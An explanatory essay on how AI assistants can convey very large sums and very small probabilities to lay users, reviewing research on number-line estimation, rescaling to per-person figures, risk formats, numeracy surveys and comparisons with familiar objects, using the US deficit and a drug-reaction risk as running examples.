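# How AI assistants should convey huge magnitudes and tiny probabilities to lay users

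## What has to get across when a number is very large or very small?

The news, medicine and public debate are full of numbers far larger or smaller than anything people count or measure themselves, such as government deficits in the trillions and side effects that occur in a few patients in a million. Teachers, journalists and doctors have long had to explain such numbers to people without technical training, and researchers have run several hundred experiments on how to do it, mostly with medical risks. People can now also take their questions about these numbers to AI assistants, the chat programs that run on large language models.

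Suppose an AI assistant receives two questions about such numbers. One user has seen a headline and asks, "The US deficit is $2 trillion. How much is that?" Another has a new prescription and asks, "The chance of a severe allergic reaction is 1 in 250,000. Is that a lot?" The allergy figure is made up. The deficit figure is a US Congressional Budget Office estimate for the eleven months from October 2025 through August 2026, reported in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

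An assistant could correctly reply that $2 trillion is two thousand billion dollars and that 1 in 250,000 is 0.0004%, but neither user is likely to learn much. The first still cannot tell that a plan to save $50 billion would close only one-fortieth of the gap, and the second still does not know whether to take the tablet. The rest of the budget would probably help the first user. Over those eleven months, the government took in $4.8 trillion and spent $6.8 trillion, so its revenue did not cover about 29 cents of every dollar it spent. What would help the second user depends on facts missing from the question, such as whether this person has ever reacted badly to a similar drug.

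### Powers of ten

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A million and a billion differ by three orders of magnitude, as do a billion and a trillion. The three words look similar in print and are about the same length, so a reader can confuse them without noticing.

Scientific notation makes the difference explicit by writing a number as a figure of at least 1 and less than 10, multiplied by a power of ten. The deficit is then 2 × 10¹² dollars and the chance of the reaction is 4 × 10⁻⁶, where the exponent is negative because the number is smaller than one. People who use the notation at work read the scale from the exponent. Many others have to decode it, and may think 10⁹ and 10¹² differ by three rather than by a factor of a thousand.

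Orders of magnitude can also measure how wrong a belief is. If the true quantity is *q* and the reader believes it is *b*, the error in orders of magnitude is log₁₀(*b*/*q*), ignoring the sign. If the deficit is about $2 trillion, someone who thinks it is $1.5 trillion is off by about an eighth of an order of magnitude, and someone who thinks it is $2 billion is off by three. The first error would matter to few people other than budget analysts, but the second would distort almost any judgement about public spending.

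### Out of whom, and over what time

The reference class of a probability is whatever its denominator counts. Here, the 250,000 could be patients who take the drug, say, or single tablets. Suppose it refers to tablets, and the user takes one a day for ten years. If every tablet carried the same independent chance of a reaction, the chance of at least one reaction over 3,650 tablets would be 1 − (1 − 1/250,000)³⁶⁵⁰, which is about 1.4%, or roughly 1 in 70. Real allergies don't follow this model exactly, since a patient who has tolerated a hundred tablets is less likely to react to the next. Still, without a reference class, "1 in 250,000" could describe two risks that differ more than a thousandfold.

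Readers who are not given a reference class may supply their own. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) is a guide for makers of patient decision aids, the leaflets and web tools that help patients choose between treatments. One of its examples is fluoxetine, an antidepressant. A doctor tells patients that the drug brings a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, meaning that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients on it will have one. Some patients may think that something will go wrong in 30% of their own sexual encounters. Readers can also mistake the period a figure covers. "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" can be mistaken for a lifetime figure when it is a yearly one for people with pre-diabetes. Trevena and colleagues prefer a longer wording that states the group and the period: every year, 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes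 develop diabetes.

Sums of money need a time period too. The deficit for the first eleven months of fiscal year 2025 was about $2.0 trillion. *12-Month Deficit Totals $1.7 Trillion, Debt Approaches 100% of GDP*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a Washington group that tracks public finances, puts the full-year deficit at $1.78 trillion. The full-year figure was smaller because in the last month the government took in roughly $0.2 trillion more than it spent. A user who hears "$2 trillion" and assumes it is the annual figure may therefore have a number about $0.2 trillion too high, though that is much less than an order of magnitude. CRFB also gave the 2025 deficit as 5.9% of gross domestic product, the value of everything the economy produces in a year, which lets users compare the deficit with the size of the economy.

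Absolute risk is the chance itself, and relative risk is the ratio between two chances. If a second drug "doubles the risk" of the allergic reaction, the relative risk is 2. The absolute risk goes from 4 in a million to 8 in a million, so four more people in every million who take the drug have a reaction. If the chance had started at 1 in 10, the same doubling would have meant 100,000 more people in every million. A reader told only that the risk "doubles" cannot tell these cases apart. Trevena and colleagues report that, compared with absolute figures, relative figures tend to make risks seem larger and to lower understanding.

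### How well adults handle numbers

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers. Psychologists usually measure it with a short test of arithmetic and probability questions. The main source for whole populations is the Survey of Adult Skills, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs about once a decade. People aged 16 to 65 complete practical tasks and receive a score from 0 to 500, on a scale divided into levels from below Level 1 to Level 5.

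In the latest round, a quarter of adults across 31 countries and economies scored at Level 1 or below in numeracy, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. The share ranged from 10% in Japan to 56% in Chile. In the United States it was 34%, up from 29% in 2017, according to *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024), a release from NCES, the federal education statistics agency.

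The OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024) describes adults at Level 1 as able to do simple sums with money or whole numbers, make sense of decimals, and look up one item at a time in a table. The average American is at Level 2. According to Education Week (2024), such a person could check a table against a graph of the same data but could not work out average monthly expenses from several months of figures. Turning $2 trillion into a share of federal spending, or 1 in 250,000 into a percentage, is probably no easier than working out that average. When an assistant leaves the conversion to the reader, a large part of the public in effect goes without it.

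The survey is only an indirect guide to how well people understand extreme numbers. Its tasks come from ordinary life, and a person who handles them well may understand a trillion no better than anyone else. People who use assistants also differ from the general population. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 44% of college graduates used chatbots for health, against 23% of people with a high-school education or less, in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. Current users are therefore likely to be somewhat more numerate than average. But assistants explain mostly in prose, so poor reading is also an obstacle, and the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* counts 31% of adults as low in literacy, numeracy or both.

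### What it can mean to understand a number

Someone who "understands" the 1-in-250,000 figure might be able to repeat it, calculate with it, or judge sensibly how small it is. These are separate abilities, and the most careful list of them comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review of experiments on presenting health numbers to lay people. The reviewers gathered 316 articles on probabilities published through 2020 and sorted the results by what each experiment measured. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers the outcomes that have a right answer, and *Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers mainly perceptions, feelings and actions. The table lists the outcomes from both papers, with the number of findings on single probabilities for each.

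| Outcome | What the reader does | With the allergic reaction | Findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identification and recall | Finds the number on the page, or repeats it once the page is gone | Answers "1 in 250,000" | 91 |
| Contrast | Picks the largest or smallest of several chances | Picks it as smaller than 1 in 40,000 | 59 |
| Categorisation | Places the chance in one of several given bands | Files it under "less than 1 in 10,000" | 19 |
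| Computation | Converts the number or calculates with it | Works out that 10 million patients would mean about 40 reactions | 49 |
| Perceived probability and feelings | Rates how large the chance seems, or how worrying it is | Rates it 1 out of 10 for size | 282 |
| Intention and behaviour | Plans to do something, or does it | Takes the tablet | 67 |
| Discrimination | Distinguishes between levels of probability | Worries less than at 1 in 2,500 | 14 |
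| Trust | Believes the information | Accepts the figure | 16 |
| Preference | Likes one format more than another | Would rather see a percentage | 86 |

Perceived probability, meaning how large a chance seems to the reader, matters most at the extremes and is easy to confuse with recall. A patient who can accurately repeat that the chance of a reaction is "1 in 250,000" may still half expect to have one. Another may forget the figure by evening but still understand that the reaction is far too rare to plan around. The first patient would do better on a recall test, but the second is arguably better informed. Feelings are distinct from both recall and perceived probability, since a reader can consistently judge a chance to be tiny and still be frightened by it if the possible outcome is death.

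The list doesn't fit the two opening questions exactly. Most of the experiments used chances above 1%, which is 2,500 times the chance of the allergic reaction. All of them dealt with health, and the counts in the table cover only probabilities, so they provide no evidence about dollars. The categories can easily be applied to a budget by replacing perceived probability with perceived size, but whether the results also apply has to be determined case by case.

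A format that improves one outcome can harm another. In *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) give the example of a risk factor. A relative difference affects people's sense of how much the factor matters, and what they intend to do about it, more than a pair of before-and-after chances does. But people calculate more accurately from the absolute chances. The 1-in-X format (such as 1 in 250,000) tends to make a chance seem larger than the equivalent percentage does. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that no format is best for everything, and that communicators have to know their goal before choosing one.

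### What an assistant can do that a leaflet cannot

The writer of a leaflet has to choose that goal once for every reader, but an assistant can find out what each person needs the number for. The person asking about the deficit may want to compare it with last year's, weigh a particular spending cut, or just picture it, and each needs a different answer. The person asking about the drug may have had a serious reaction before. If so, the published figure describes the wrong reference class, and the assistant should advise them to speak to a doctor or pharmacist first. An assistant can also notice from a follow-up question that its first explanation failed, and try another. Health researchers call part of this tailoring, which means fitting information to one person's characteristics.

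Questions take the user's time. In the Pew survey, 28% of US adults said they use chatbots to get health information quickly, the most common of the eight reasons the survey listed. An assistant should probably give a usable answer immediately and then ask one question, rather than start with a series of questions.

Many people now rely on these explanations. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Pew found that 22% use chatbots to learn about treatments, where a rare side effect would come up. Of the people who use chatbots for health, 95% called the information at least somewhat helpful. That finding is closer to the last row of the table than to the first, because it shows that people like the answers, not whether they could repeat a figure or judge its size. In another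 Pew survey, reported by Healthcare Dive, more than 40% said that chatbot health information was easy to understand, but only 18% rated the chatbots as extremely or very accurate.

Readers have some reason to doubt the numbers a chatbot gives them. An editor can check a leaflet before it goes to print, but nobody checks each reply in a chat. A language model can produce a side-effect rate with no source, and the reader is unlikely to notice, because 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 250,000 sound equally plausible for something rare. In a 2024 KFF poll, 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false in what chatbots told them. A model can also get the arithmetic wrong, though a strong model is perhaps more likely to use the wrong denominator than to divide incorrectly. It might divide a yearly total by a monthly one, or divide by the number of tablets when the evidence counted patients.

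An assistant's usual way of stating risk can also do harm on a larger scale than any leaflet. Doctors explain risk in many different ways, and some of their distortions cancel out across a population. If one widely used assistant always gives small chances in the 1-in-X format, it distorts them in the same direction for everyone who asks. In the US, 22% of adults, or close to 60 million people, ask chatbots about treatments, so even a slight exaggeration repeated in every answer could shift a large part of the country's view of its medicines.

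A faithful explanation of scale gives the reader a sense of a quantity's size and uncertainty that matches the evidence. An explanation with correct figures is still unfaithful if the reader misjudges how large or small the quantity is.

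## Do people grasp billions and trillions better when they are rescaled?

Rescaling means restating a quantity in another unit or as a rate, such as per person or per day. It is probably the quickest way for an assistant to help the user who asked about the deficit. Divided among about 340 million Americans, $2 trillion is about $5,900 each. Whether the user then understands the deficit any better depends partly on how people misunderstand the original figure, which psychologists have mostly studied by asking people to mark numbers on a line.

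### Where people put a million

In a number-line task, participants see a horizontal line with a number at each end and mark where another number belongs. If the line is a metre long and runs from 1 thousand to 1 billion, 1 million belongs about a millimetre from the left end, because a million is a thousandth of a billion.

In *Estimating Large Numbers*, Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) asked American adults to place numbers on lines in the range from a thousand to a trillion. About half spaced the numbers roughly correctly. Nearly all the others put 1 million about halfway between 1 thousand and 1 billion, which is about 500 times too far along. A Nautilus article on the research, *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, puts the share who made this error at about 35% and warns that the samples were not large.

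Earlier theories held that people who misjudge large numbers compress them logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase takes up the same length of line. That would also put a million in the middle, but 500 million would be about 95% of the way to a billion. The participants who made the error spaced numbers evenly within each half of the line, which puts 500 million at about 75%. Landy and colleagues suggest that these people treat "thousand, million, billion, trillion" as a list of equal steps, like "one, two, three, four".

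Someone who spaces "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" evenly on a number line will be right about some comparisons and badly wrong about others. Participants were generally good at comparing 2 million with 800 million, according to Nautilus, but many treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical. On an evenly spaced line from a thousand to a trillion, $50 billion falls 68% of the way along, when its true place is 5%. A reader who thinks this way could easily believe that a $50 billion saving greatly reduces a $2 trillion deficit. When Landy and colleagues asked participants to evaluate imaginary geopolitical scenarios, those who spaced the number words evenly were more optimistic about political strategies that would achieve very little.

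Even people who place large numbers accurately on a line seem to rely on the words "thousand", "million" and "billion". In a follow-up, *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation*, Landy's group found that most or all participants showed sudden jumps in their marks and response times near the boundaries between these categories. Accurate participants exaggerated the differences between numbers within a category, while inaccurate ones shifted their marks towards its centre.

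An assistant could avoid the boundary between "billion" and "trillion" by stating both sums in billions. "Two thousand billion dollars" is not much use by itself, but next to a saving of 50 billion dollars it makes the ratio visible. This is an inference from the number-line results, and the experiments did not test it. Writing out all the zeros probably won't solve the problem. Landy found that it helps no more than the words "million" and "billion", and in unpublished work mentioned by Nautilus, powers of ten could confuse people further.

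### How much a mark on a line reveals

People may misplace a number on a number line because the notation is unfamiliar, not because they have a poor sense of quantity. In *Knowledge on the line*, Chesney and Matthews (2013) used ranges in which adults normally space numbers correctly, but wrote the numbers in less familiar formats. The adults' marks then bunched up in a pattern that looked logarithmic, which some psychologists had taken as a sign of how the mind represents numbers. If unfamiliarity causes part of the trouble with billions, practice and better wording might reduce it.

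People's explanations can also conflict with where they place a number on a line. When 128 trainee teachers placed one billion on a line from zero to one trillion, only 20% of the answers were in proportion. The researchers also asked the trainees to explain their placements and found nine strategies. *Large Number Placements on a Bounded Number Line* (2022) compares those strategies with the patterns that psychologists infer from placements alone, and reports inconsistencies between the trainees' placements and their explanations. An assistant checking whether a user has understood "trillion" would therefore do better to ask for a reason as well as an answer.

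Still, people who are better at the number line also make slightly better estimates of real quantities. In *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities* (Kreis, Groß and Pachur, 2024), 286 German speakers estimated the populations of 32 countries, with a typical error of 0.36 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2.3. A difference of one standard deviation on the line went with a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations in the estimates. A second experiment, with 592 people, found the link again after allowing for how much they knew about the countries. It made no difference whether the line ended at 1,000 or at 100 million, though even 100 million is four orders of magnitude short of a trillion.

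### When a larger number changes nothing

Some people can tell that one number is far larger than another and still react to both the same way. ZNetwork's *Putting Numbers in Context* quotes David Leonhardt, then an editor at The New York Times, as saying that people read very large numbers as "a lot of money" or "a really big number". Psychologists call it scope neglect when the value people place on something barely changes with its amount.

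The best-known example is a 1992 survey in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Some read that the ponds affected 2,000 migrating birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only a tenth more to protect a hundred times as many birds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that readers pictured a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and based their offers on that image.

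The main objection is that these answers may not be mistakes. A household with a limited budget may want to give about $80 to a decent cause whatever its size. Critics also point out that the questionnaire described the deaths as shares of the bird population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", which made the three cases sound alike. So the survey is poor evidence that people cannot grasp 200,000, but it suggests that a single rescaled figure can hide a difference that the raw counts would show.

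Government spending is a better test, because a voter who cares about cost should care whether a bill costs a thousand times more. *Too Big to Comprehend?* (Saiewitz and Piercey, 2019) found no difference in support for proposed spending between "$718 billion" and "$718 million". Support did depend on cost when participants saw the sums rescaled to a cost per household. With roughly 130 million households in the United States, the larger bill would cost each about $5,500 and the smaller one about $5.50.

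### Four experiments on government spending

Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022), in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, tested rescaling more thoroughly, in four experiments with about 400 people each. All participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

In the first experiment, which ran early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 392 people read about a relief package and rated from 0 to 100 how effective it would be. Some read that Congress had passed a $100 billion package, and others a $2 trillion one. Two further groups read about a payment to each taxpayer of either $1,200 or $24,000. The larger sum is twenty times the smaller in both pairs, but going from $100 billion to $2 trillion raised the ratings by about 10 points, while going from $1,200 to $24,000 raised them by about 36.

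This result supports rescaling less strongly than it seems to. The payments were a separate part of the relief, not the national packages divided by the population, which would have come to about $300 and $6,000 per person. Readers also know what $24,000 would do for a family, and there is no correct answer for how effective the relief would be. The result does bear on how people represent numbers. If people sensed numbers purely logarithmically, two pairs with the same ratio should feel equally far apart, but these pairs did not.

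The task in the next experiment did have a right answer. After seeing the costs of eight government programmes for three seconds each, 401 people ranked the programmes by cost from memory. Some saw national totals, such as $3 billion, and others saw the same costs per person, which made that programme $10. Anyone who got the whole order right earned a $5 bonus, and 34 people did. The researchers counted how many of the 28 possible pairs of programmes each person put in the right order. People who saw costs per person averaged 19.2 correct pairs (69%), compared with 17.9 (64%) for people who saw national totals. Guessing would give 50%.

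Rescaling also helps when the unit is neither personal nor familiar. The researchers repeated the experiment with 399 people, using a "capitol dome" equal to the estimated $20 million cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol. A $1 billion programme then costs 50 domes. People who saw domes ordered 19.9 pairs correctly, against 18.3 with national totals. This gain was at least as large as the gain from per-person figures, so familiarity with amounts like $10 can't be the main reason those figures help.

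In the last experiment, another 399 people chose which of two programmes to fund, eight times over. One programme in each pair cost millions and the other billions. In half of the pairs, the programmes had the same purpose and the same grade for effectiveness, so the cheaper one was the obvious choice. People chose the cheaper programme 69% of the time when they saw costs per person and 63% when they saw totals. These percentages include the pairs in which the programmes differed in quality, so the ideal figure was below 100%.

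Boyce-Jacino and colleagues conclude that people represent very large numbers more noisily, and that smaller numbers are easier to tell apart. The mix of millions and billions in the national totals could also explain their results. Readers had to remember that $600 million is less than $3 billion even though 600 is more than 3. Expressing costs per person or in domes put every programme in the same unit and removed this difficulty. If this is the main cause, writing the costs as $0.6 billion and $3 billion would help about as much without any division, but the experiments did not test that format.

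Either way, the gains were modest. The ranking task tested contrast and recall, two of the outcomes listed earlier, but not whether a person who hears a single figure, like the user with the headline, gets a sound idea of its size. The costs in the dome experiment ranged only from $20 million to $15 billion. Trillions appeared only in the relief-package experiment, where the two scales did not describe the same money.

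### Turning dollars into seconds

Time is a popular unit for explaining the words "million", "billion" and "trillion". A million seconds is 11.6 days, a billion seconds is 31.7 years, and a trillion seconds is about 31,700 years. The mathematician Steven Strogatz told Nautilus that "everybody gets it when you say it like that". This is a teacher's experience and not an experiment, but the comparison might work because people have lived through 12 days and can imagine 32 years.

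People have no intuitive sense of a trillion seconds, or about 31,700 years. That is several times longer than recorded history, and many readers may not distinguish it from 317,000 years. Converting to seconds also shows only that a trillion is a thousand billions, not whether $2 trillion is a lot for a government to borrow.

In *Dealing with Big Numbers*, Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley (2016) tried hierarchical alignment, which introduces such scales in stages. Learners start with a familiar span of time on a line. They then draw a longer span on a line of the same length, mark where the earlier span would fall on it, and repeat this with longer and longer spans. A classroom version begins with the student's own life on a one-metre line and reaches the Earth's 4.6 billion years on the tenth line. The activity made people's estimates of times and distances more accurate, and the improvement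 carried over to numbers associated with events and objects. People's errors still differed between time, space and plain number, so a good sense of one does not guarantee a good sense of another.

An assistant could borrow the idea by multiplying by a thousand at each step: a thousand seconds is about 17 minutes, a million is 11.6 days, and so on. But the classroom activity took an hour and a half and included corrections from a teacher, so a few lines in a chat might have a much smaller effect.

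### Choosing a divisor to suit the argument

A rescaled figure can be correct but misleading. The table shows four ways to restate the $2 trillion deficit and a $50 billion saving over the same eleven months.

| Unit | Deficit | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National total | $2 trillion | $50 billion |
| Per person | $5,900 | $147 |
| Per person per day | $17.60 | 44 cents |
| Whole country, per minute | $4.1 million | $104,000 |

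The deficit is about forty times the saving in every row, but a reader who sees only one cell could come away with almost any view of the saving. An opponent of the plan would say it saves 44 cents a day, while a supporter could add up ten years of similar savings and announce half a trillion dollars.

Politicians and lobby groups more often choose the larger figure. The Irish Times' *The problem with people being numb to big numbers* (2023) recommends figures per head as a defence, and cites a press release that puts the economic contribution of flexible working at "a huge £37 billion". Divided among the UK's roughly 68 million people, that is around £540 each. Adding up several years also makes a sum look larger. ZNetwork describes a figure that turned out to cover ten years, and to equal a little over 0.6% of projected GDP and 2.7% of the federal budget. A longer period increases a probability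 too, as with the daily tablets in the first section.

Dividing by the population makes nearly any sum look small. In *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) built a system that does this automatically for sums of money in news articles, turning any $100 million into "about $0.30 per person in the United States". Their example sentences include ones about a cut to the military budget, the Cincinnati Reds' spending on baseball salaries, and Walmart's purchase of a startup. The per-person figure is somewhat relevant to the military cut, since taxpayers fund the military. But the public as a whole doesn't pay for the Reds or for Walmart's acquisitions, so dividing by the population is irrelevant there. A comparison with total baseball salaries or Walmart's revenue would be more informative. The next section covers how to choose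 such comparisons.

Readers seem to like per-person figures. Cao and colleagues asked 62 people to act as editors and pick the most helpful addition, if any, to each of a set of news quotes. They picked the per-person figure 24% of the time, as often as a figure that a system had matched to the context, and they picked it more often as the sums grew from millions to trillions. The study measured people's preferences, not their understanding, but an assistant that learns from users' approval might well divide everything by the population.

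Even with public money, an equal share is only a way of picturing the total. People pay very different amounts of tax, and the government borrows to cover a deficit, so no one receives a bill for $5,900. The same deficit would be about $15,000 per household. An explanation can also mislead by dividing the costs but not the benefits. A programme that costs "$3 per person" and "creates 10,000 jobs" sounds like a bargain because the reader is comparing one person's share of the cost with the total gain. For 340 million people, the cost is a little over $1 billion, or about $100,000 per job. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues raise the related possibility that smaller numbers change how people see a programme's benefits, but leave it to future research.

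The period over which an amount is stated matters too. De La Rosa, Sussman and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating amounts in terms of commonly used budgeting periods increases intentions*, ran two field experiments with 16,696 people on low incomes who might be able to claim a child tax credit. Describing the benefit over a period that people commonly budget for raised intentions to claim it by 16 to 26%. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives the amounts as $300 a month or $69 a week, both about $3,600 a year. The experiments show that the choice of period can change what people plan to do, but because they measured intentions, they don't show that people understand a weekly figure better. A weekly amount helps someone working out whether a benefit will cover the groceries, while someone comparing it with a yearly tax bill needs the annual total.

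### Miles per gallon

Dividing by a fixed number at least keeps quantities in proportion. Some other changes of unit do not, and fuel economy is the standard example. Suppose two households each drive 10,000 miles a year. One replaces a car that does 10 miles per gallon with one that does 20, and the other goes from 25 to 50. The jump from 25 to 50 looks larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite answer:

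| Change of car | Gallons a year before | Gallons a year after | Gallons saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 20 miles per gallon | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 25 to 50 miles per gallon | 400 | 200 | 200 |

Richard Larrick and Jack Soll called this error the miles-per-gallon illusion in 2008. People tend to judge the fuel saved by the difference in miles per gallon, but gallons are the denominator, so each extra mile per gallon saves less fuel than the one before. In gallons per 100 miles, the two changes are from 10 to 5 and from 4 to 2, so the larger saving is obvious. Cao and colleagues report that people in Larrick and Soll's research made better decisions about fuel efficiency when they saw gallons per 100 miles.

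The same reasoning works for other ratios. An assistant should put what the user pays for or wants to reduce in the numerator and keep the denominator fixed. A hospital manager who wants to cut waiting should see hours per patient, not patients per hour. This illusion is also worse than the distortions in the deficit table. Those never changed the order of the quantities, but here a reader who understands each number can still pick the wrong car to replace.

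### What to state when rescaling

An assistant that rescales a sum should keep the original total and the period it covers in the answer, so that the user can match it to the headline. It should also state what the divisor counts and how large it is, because "$5,900 each" could mean per person, per taxpayer or per household. If no one will pay or receive the share, the assistant should say so. It should divide any other sum the user needs for comparison by the same number, including any benefit that accompanies a cost.

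To rescale the deficit for a user, an assistant might write: "From October 2025 through August 2026, the US government spent $6.8 trillion and took in $4.8 trillion, so it was $2 trillion short. Divided among 340 million people, it spent about $20,000 each and took in about $14,100, which leaves a gap of about $5,900 each. You won't get a bill for that, because the government borrows the money." If the user then asks about a plan to save $50 billion, the assistant can say it would reduce the gap by about $147 per person.

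## When does comparing a quantity with something familiar help?

Dividing the deficit among the population still leaves the reader with a sum of money to judge. An explanation can instead compare a quantity with something the reader already knows, which researchers call a reference object. According to Microsoft, for example, Americans who asked its search engine Bing how big Pakistan is got the area, 307,373 square miles, along with a comparison to California. Numerical perspectives include both phrases like "about twice the size of California" and per-person figures.

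### Building a comparison

To build a comparison, a writer picks a reference object, divides the quantity by the object's size to get a multiplier, and puts the result into words. Pakistan covers 307,373 square miles and California about 163,700, so the multiplier is about 1.88, and the writer can say that Pakistan is about twice the size of California. Cao and colleagues built a system that follows the same steps for sums of money in the news. It rounds the multiplier to one significant figure and inserts it into a template such as "about X times the value of". For multipliers below 1, it uses a percentage.

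*Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-Expression Strategies* (Hullman, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes three forms of comparison. The simplest needs no multiplier and names a familiar object of about the same size. For example, 28 pounds is about the weight of a microwave. The second expresses a measurement as a multiple of a familiar object, so 3 feet is twice the height of a single bed. The third represents a pair of quantities with two familiar objects in the same ratio, such as a sugar bowl and a watering can for the volumes of Mercury and the Earth.

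How well any of these works depends on what the reader believes about the reference object. Suppose the true quantity is *q*, the object's true size is *r*, and the rounded multiplier is *m*. A reader who believes that the object's size is *s* will put the quantity at *m* × *s*. The error in orders of magnitude is then

log₁₀(*ms*/*q*) = log₁₀(*mr*/*q*) + log₁₀(*s*/*r*).

The first term on the right comes from rounding, and the second from the reader's mistake about the object. Describing Pakistan as the size of two Californias overstates its area by 6.5%, or only 0.03 orders of magnitude. If the reader thinks California is half its real size, that mistake contributes 0.3, ten times as much. An unfamiliar reference object therefore usually causes more error than a rough multiplier.

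### Experiments with readers

For *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) had online workers write perspectives for numbers in news articles. In three randomised experiments with over 3,200 people, readers who saw perspectives were better at recalling numbers they had read, estimating numbers they had not read, and noticing when the researchers had altered a number. Hullman and colleagues put the gain in recall and estimation at roughly 10 to 15%.

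The Marketing Society's *The power of context* gives some of the wordings, which restated 300 million American firearms as about one for every person in the country and a million homeless people in Honduras as about 12% of the population. A reader who forgets "300 million" can work it out again from "one each". The Honduran percentage tells foreign readers how badly the storm hit a country whose population they probably don't know. Both examples use a population, so they are close to rescaling, and the overall gain does not show how much a comparison with an object would add. The gain also doesn't explain why perspectives work, and the Microsoft researchers wondered whether readers remembered a number better simply because the sentence repeated it.

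*To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) tested which comparisons work best, in experiments where over 1,000 people compared the areas and populations of countries with those of US states. Familiar states with simple multipliers worked best, even when they were less precise. For example, Americans grasped Pakistan's area more easily as two Californias than as five Georgias, although five Georgias is closer, at about 3% off. The benefits lasted six weeks.

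However, comparisons did not eliminate people's errors. In Decision Science News' *You probably underestimate the populations of Eastern states*, Goldstein reports that people underestimated the areas of nearly all US states. They still underestimated countries' areas after reading a comparison, though by less than before. This fits the formula above, because someone who underestimates California's area will also underestimate Pakistan's when the two are compared.

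Hullman and colleagues showed 120 people pictures of objects such as a grand piano and a chest of drawers, and asked them to set a slider to each object's weight, height, length or volume. With no help, people were off by 35% on average. The average error fell to 28.5% when the screen also named familiar objects about as large as the current guess, but only to 34.7% when it restated the guess as a multiple of another object. The researchers suspect that the multiples took too much effort to interpret because they changed every time the slider moved. A fixed multiple may work better, as it did for Pakistan.

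In a separate test, 31 people read news excerpts and rated how much the content helped them understand a measurement. Both kinds of comparison raised the ratings by about two points on a seven-point scale. People rated multiples as helpful here, even though multiples had not made anyone more accurate in the other task. Developers therefore can't tell from users' ratings alone whether a comparison improves accuracy.

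Comparisons can also be tailored to the reader. In 2016, Yea-Seul Kim, Jessica Hullman and Maneesh Agrawala built a tool that restated distances and areas using landmarks near the reader. It ranked landmarks by how well known they were, how close they were and how large the multiplier would be. Cao and colleagues report that users rated these comparisons above generic ones. They give the example of someone in San Francisco reading that 50 square kilometres is about four times the area of Golden Gate Park. The park covers about 4 square kilometres, so the multiplier should be about 12. A local reader might well trust the wrong figure because the park is so familiar.

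Comparisons can also help with more abstract quantities. In *Putting scientific results in perspective*, Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) tested ways to explain standardised effect sizes, which express the difference between two groups relative to how much individuals vary. One was to compare a treatment's effect with a familiar difference, such as the difference in height between people of different ages. This was as effective as more precise statements at reducing misperceptions.

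Most of this evidence comes from sizes people already have some feel for, such as furniture and US states. Familiar comparisons are harder to find for extreme numbers. When Cao and colleagues asked online workers to propose reference objects for sums from $1 to $1 trillion, the workers had more trouble with the extreme amounts.

### Automatic comparisons before and after language models

Programmers first tried to automate comparisons with lists of facts. A browser extension called Dictionary of Numbers inserted comparisons from a small hand-made collection, so it had nothing suitable for many numbers. Chaganty and Liang (2016), in *How Much is 131 Million Dollars?*, tried to cover more numbers by multiplying facts together. Their system had 142 facts, each with a value and a unit, and it searched for products with the same unit as the number being explained, which produced 1,124 formulas.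 A statistical model then ranked the formulas, mainly by how familiar the facts were and how naturally they went together, and a neural network turned the top-ranked formula into English.

"How Much is 131 Million Dollars?" (Chaganty and Liang, 2016) compares the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's transfer fee to "about the cost to employ everyone in Texas over a lunch period". Multiplying the yearly cost of an employee ($71,000) by the population of Texas (27 million) and the length of a lunch break (30 minutes) gives about $109 million. The units are correct, but the comparison is misleading because the calculation spreads a year's pay over every hour of the year, including nights and weekends. With a 40-hour working week, that half-hour would cost about $460 million, more than three times the fee.

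Composing facts added little for readers. For 211 numbers from the news, Chaganty and Liang asked online workers to judge both the composed comparison and the single fact closest in size. A majority found only the composed comparison useful for 63 numbers, only the single fact useful for 61, both useful for 31, and neither useful for 56. The most common problem with the composed comparisons was that they were irrelevant to the article.

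Cao and colleagues compared three methods. Their rule-based method was the per-person division described in the previous section. For the crowdsourced method, 118 people proposed 145 reference objects, others rated them for helpfulness and familiarity, and a third group looked up their true values. Only 34 objects remained after these steps. The contextual method searched 4,228 objects for one close in meaning to the sentence and likely to be familiar, judging by visits to Wikipedia pages. It could compare a baseball team's wage bill with all baseball salaries, while the crowdsourced method always described $100 million as the cost of a high-end private jet.

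In the editing test described earlier, people chose the per-person and contextual comparisons 24% of the time each and the crowdsourced ones 17% of the time, and they added nothing 35% of the time. Cao and colleagues conclude that offering all three is better than using any single method. But people will naturally pick something more often when they have three options than when they have one, so this is weak evidence for giving a reader three comparisons at once.

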